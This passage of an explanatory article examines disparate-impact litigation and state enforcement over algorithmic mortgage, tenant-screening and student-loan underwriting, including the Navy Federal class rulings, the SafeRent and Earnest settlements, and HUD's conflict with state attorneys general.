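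CNN acknowledged that the public data left out credit scores, available cash and the applicant's history with the lender. Navy Federal objected on the same grounds, according to CU Times' *Most Claims Against Navy Federal's Racial Mortgage Approval Disparities Are Dismissed* (2024). The plaintiffs also cited a National Credit Union Administration report, which found that credit unions in general were 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely to deny minority applicants as white ones. That report warned against treating its figures as evidence of discrimination, because they too left out important credit-risk factors.

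Eight Black applicants and one Latino applicant sued Navy Federal in federal court in Virginia. They could not describe its algorithm because Navy Federal keeps the inputs and weights secret, so they alleged that every applicant fills out the same form, that some answers can be proxies for race, and that a single proprietary algorithm processes the answers.

In May 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue under both the Fair Housing Act and ECOA. She considered it enough at that stage that the approval rates showed a disparity and the complaint alleged that the algorithm had caused it. The same complaint would have had much more trouble under HUD's 2020 rule, which required plaintiffs to offer facts showing that a policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary". Plaintiffs who have never seen an algorithm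 would struggle to do that.

But Judge Brinkema also ruled out a class action. She compared the proposed class to "apples, oranges, grapefruits and bananas" because the plaintiffs had applied for different kinds of loans.

If Black and white applicants seek different types of loans, their overall approval rates can differ even when their approval rates for each type are the same. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applications for purchase mortgages and 40% of applications for home-equity loans, whatever the applicant's race. Of 1,000 white applicants, 900 apply for purchase mortgages and 100 for home-equity loans, so the lender approves 760. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 300 apply for purchase mortgages and 700 for home-equity loans, so it approves 520. The overall gap is 24 percentage points. This effect could not explain CNN's figures, which covered only one type of mortgage, but it could undermine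 a comparison across all of a lender's products.

In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit partly reversed the decision by a vote of 2 to 1. Its opinion is attached to Navy Federal Credit Union's *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026). The court agreed that the plaintiffs could not seek damages as a class, because applicants from several states who wanted different products differed too much. But it revived their request to represent a class seeking a court order against the practice. That kind of class needs a common question, but common questions don't have to outweigh individual ones.

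Judge Toby Heytens, writing for the majority, said common questions might include whether Navy Federal uses one algorithm for every applicant and, if so, whether the algorithm causes the disparity and whether a legitimate interest justifies it. These questions closely follow the first two steps of a disparate-impact case. The majority accepted that the evidence might show that Navy Federal has no uniform process, but said the plaintiffs should have a chance to find out.

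Judge Julius Richardson dissented in part, noting that the complaint contained little about how Navy Federal underwrites its loans. He also warned that an applicant not named in the suit could lose a strong claim because the named plaintiffs argued a weak one. A judgment binds every member of a class like this, with or without their consent.

A class that can seek a court order but not damages suits a disparate-impact case fairly well, because Justice Kennedy wanted remedies to focus on ending the offending practice. If the plaintiffs win, Navy Federal might have to change its model for everyone. But without classwide damages, the credit union has less reason to settle, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have less reason to spend years on the case.

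Navy Federal, which calls itself the leading lender to Black borrowers, wants the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The Chief Justice gave it until June 9, 2026 to request review, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al* (2026). Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, the case can continue in Virginia, possibly with a class seeking a court order but without one seeking damages.

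In a later motion to dismiss, Navy Federal Credit Union also contested the plaintiffs' individual claims, arguing that they still had not connected the "secret" algorithm to their own denials and that their denial letters gave ordinary credit reasons. But a denial letter is weak evidence against a disparate-impact claim. Even if a letter accurately cites a high debt-to-income ratio, the plaintiff can still argue that the lender's debt limit is unjustified.

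### Two cases at different stages

The California and Virginia rulings are compatible because the plaintiffs had to meet different standards. The plaintiffs suing Navy Federal in Virginia only had to allege that one algorithm affected everyone, while those suing Wells Fargo in California had to prove it. After years of access to Wells Fargo's records, they had instead found a mix of scorecards, rules and human underwriters.

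Secrecy about a lending process can therefore help plaintiffs early in a case, because a court may assume the process is uniform when the plaintiffs allege that it is. Once they see the process, they have to choose a part to challenge and produce statistics about that part. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs redefined their classes after seeing the bank's records, but their statistics still did not connect the gap to the software.

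Private disparate-impact claims can also fail without a dispute over a class. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for the lender in a case brought by an investment company, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026). The Chamber had asked the court to hold that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims, but in summarizing the outcome it reports only that the trial court had not abused its discretion.

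### When another company supplies the score

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Massachusetts renters with housing vouchers challenged a tenant score that landlords got from an outside company, SafeRent. They alleged that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and ignoring that a voucher would pay much of the rent. In 2023 a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claim against SafeRent go forward. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to limits on scoring voucher holders.

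*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* concerned a tool that told landlords whether an applicant had a disqualifying criminal record. In 2019 a judge ruled in the case that a screening company could be liable. But in 2023, after a trial, the court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims, largely because the landlord chose the settings and decided whom to accept.

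The difference comes partly from how much the outside company decides. SafeRent calculated a score from inputs that landlords did not control, while CoreLogic's customers chose which records counted. A credit score used in mortgage lending is more like SafeRent's product, but lenders choose the cut-off, so its developer could make the same argument as CoreLogic. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would find that harder, because they set their own underwriting standards.

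### State rules and investigations

States can pass and enforce their own anti-discrimination laws, and several have responded to the federal retreat. The *September White Paper* (2026) from the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, reports that Illinois and New Jersey moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability. A similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York reminded lenders that its fair-lending law still applied.

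New Jersey finalized its disparate-impact rule on December 15, 2025. The rule covers lending, housing and employment, and applies to a practice that "actually or predictably results in" a disproportionately negative effect, as quoted by RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. That wording resembles HUD's "caused or predictably will cause", so a plaintiff might be able to challenge a model before it rejects anyone.

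The state had already issued guidance in January 2025 on how its law applies to automated decisions. Under that guidance, a business can be liable for an algorithm's disparate impact even if it did not intend to discriminate and even if another company built the tool. HUD's 2019 proposal, by contrast, would have protected many lenders that used someone else's model.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be rejected or offered worse terms. It also alleged that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact and had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and keep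 written policies for them.

The Earnest case achieved some of what private mortgage plaintiffs have been seeking. Investigators identified one input, explained whom it harmed and got the lender to change its practices. That input, the default rate at an applicant's college, was unusually easy to challenge. It describes other people's repayment, so it is harder to justify than the applicant's own late payments. A typical mortgage model has fewer inputs like this.

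Massachusetts based its case partly on ECOA. Relying on ECOA has been riskier since the CFPB amended Regulation B in July 2026, so another state bringing the same case today would want a firm basis in its own law.

On September 17, 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. They said that federal and state protections remained enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The guidance does not create new rights, and a lender would learn more about its risk from how many cases those states bring than from the guidance.

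State enforcement against mortgage companies began well before 2022. In a comment to HUD, the Connecticut Attorney General (2021) listed disparate-impact cases under state law, including a 2006 Pennsylvania decision about predatory subprime mortgages.

### Unfair practices as an alternative claim

A state can also argue that a model is unfair to consumers, without relying on discrimination law. All 50 states ban unfair or deceptive business practices, as Gillis and colleagues explain, and both attorneys general and consumers can sue under these laws. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs included such a claim under California law.

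Under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A rejected mortgage applicant might be able to avoid the injury by applying to another lender, but not if most lenders use the same software. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better model, although it would presumably help to show that the lender could get the same benefits with less harm.

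Weighing injuries against benefits can produce a different result from a disparate-impact test. In the earlier example, the alternative model approves 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white applicants, with eight more defaults. A court that counted every consumer equally would find that the alternative rejects as many applicants and has slightly higher costs, so it might well prefer the lender's current model. To favor the alternative, the court would have to treat the racial gap as an injury in itself. Partly for this reason, Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a separate test from disparate impact.

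Under President Biden, federal agencies tried to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. The Federal Trade Commission did so in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers, though one commissioner objected that the commission's statute was not an antidiscrimination law. The CFPB added discrimination to its examination manual for unfair practices in 2022, but a federal court threw out the change in 2023, and the CFPB abandoned its appeal in 2025. State courts interpret their own statutes and could decide differently.

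Seven states also exempt most lenders from their unfair-practices laws, and five do not let successful plaintiffs recover legal fees. Two states require consumers who lose to pay the defendant's legal fees. These laws are most useful where the attorney general is already interested in lending, and those states may already have disparate-impact laws.

### HUD's dispute with the states

HUD pays state and local agencies to investigate housing complaints if it has certified their laws as substantially equivalent to the Fair Housing Act. In September 2025, HUD threatened to revoke the certification of agencies that enforce broader laws, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026). Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in California on March 16, 2026. They argue that HUD violated the Administrative Procedure Act and constitutional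 limits on attaching conditions to federal money.

Democratic attorneys general have sued HUD over limits on fair housing enforcement, and about $10.7 million in funding for state investigations is at stake, according to the Structured Finance Association's *HUD Sued by Democratic AGs Over Fair Housing Limitations* (2026). HUD Secretary Scott Turner called the suit "political lawfare". It appears to be separate from the suit over HUD's funding of state enforcement, which states agreed to drop.

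An agency that lost its certification could still enforce its state's law, but without HUD's money or referrals. The remaining complaints under the federal law would go back to HUD. According to figures in The Washington Informer, private groups, HUD and the Justice Department handled about 79% of the 32,321 fair housing complaints made in 2024, which leaves about 6,750 for state and local agencies. HUD handled fewer than 1,600. If a quarter of the state and local complaints moved to HUD, its caseload would roughly double.

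The effect on lenders would depend on where they operate. America's Credit Unions' *States Sue HUD Over Fair Housing Enforcement* says HUD's policy could reduce state investigations in some areas and focus the remaining ones on intentional discrimination. In February 2026, a group of attorneys general argued that repealing HUD's disparate-impact rule would give state agencies more enforcement work and weaken deterrence, according to Orrick's *State attorneys general oppose HUD proposal to rescind discriminatory effects standard* (2026).

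The Trump administration has also considered overriding state law. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the U.S. Attorney General to determine whether federal law preempts state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. In a December 2025 order, he created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and criticized Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which had not yet taken effect.

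An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Fair Housing Act gives the administration little basis for overriding one. The Act preserves state laws that protect the same rights and invalidates those that require or permit discrimination. The administration would have a better chance arguing in court that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders into unconstitutional racial balancing, but that argument would also threaten disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act.

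### The lenders' complaint about conflicting standards

National lenders usually want one model for the whole country, but they now have to satisfy both states that expect them to look for racial disparities and federal officials who distrust attempts to reduce them. Wells Fargo has faced pressure from both sides. Rejected applicants accused it of turning away too many minority borrowers, and in October 2026 HUD publicized a Wall Street Journal report, *Wells Fargo Faces Regulator Probe Over Efforts to Boost Black Homeownership* (2026).

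If a lender compares models' results by race and picks the one with the smaller gap, New Jersey may approve of the choice, while a federal official may see it as evidence of intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could reduce this risk by explaining which comparisons they consider lawful.

The conflict is smaller for mortgages than for other loans. New Jersey's definition is close to the federal test that has applied to mortgages since 2013, and private plaintiffs can sue under the Fair Housing Act in every state. A mortgage lender that stopped testing its model because federal examiners had lost interest would still risk a lawsuit in Texas, for example. For car loans and credit cards, a lender might face clear disparate-impact liability in New Jersey and a disputed claim under ECOA elsewhere, so a uniform national policy is harder to design.

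### How much of HUD's role others can take over

Unlike the two groups of mortgage plaintiffs, HUD, the Justice Department and state attorneys general do not need a judge to certify a class, so they can challenge a policy that affected 100,000 people without first proving that all of them belong in one lawsuit. Judge Donato noted this difference when he rejected a comparison with a 1977 employment case that the federal government had brought. The agencies still have to prove causation, but they can investigate before deciding which practice to challenge.

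A state attorney general can therefore do much of what HUD would do in a case against a lender that operates in that state, as Earnest shows for an underwriting model. State investigators have less power over national banks such as Wells Fargo. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general could sue a national bank to enforce a fair-lending law, but could not use the office's own subpoenas to inspect the bank's records before suing. An attorney general who wants to examine a national bank's model has to sue first, much like a private plaintiff.

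State action also protects applicants unevenly. Fourteen attorneys general signed the September guidance, and a settlement with one of them does not have to change how a lender treats applicants in other states. The lender might find it cheaper to use the revised model everywhere, but it could also keep the old one in states that are not investigating it.

Private groups handled about 74% of fair housing complaints in 2024. Most of those complaints concern rentals, where a group can send Black and white testers to the same landlord and compare how the landlord treats them. Testers cannot easily do this with an underwriting model, because a realistic application needs a credit file and financial records. A group that suspects that a lender's model discriminates usually has to begin with HMDA data, and it may need much more evidence, as the Wells Fargo case shows.

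A rejected applicant is worst off if the lender is a national bank and her state has little interest in fair lending. She can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, but she may have to find a lawyer who will pay for experts to study an entire lending system over a single loan.
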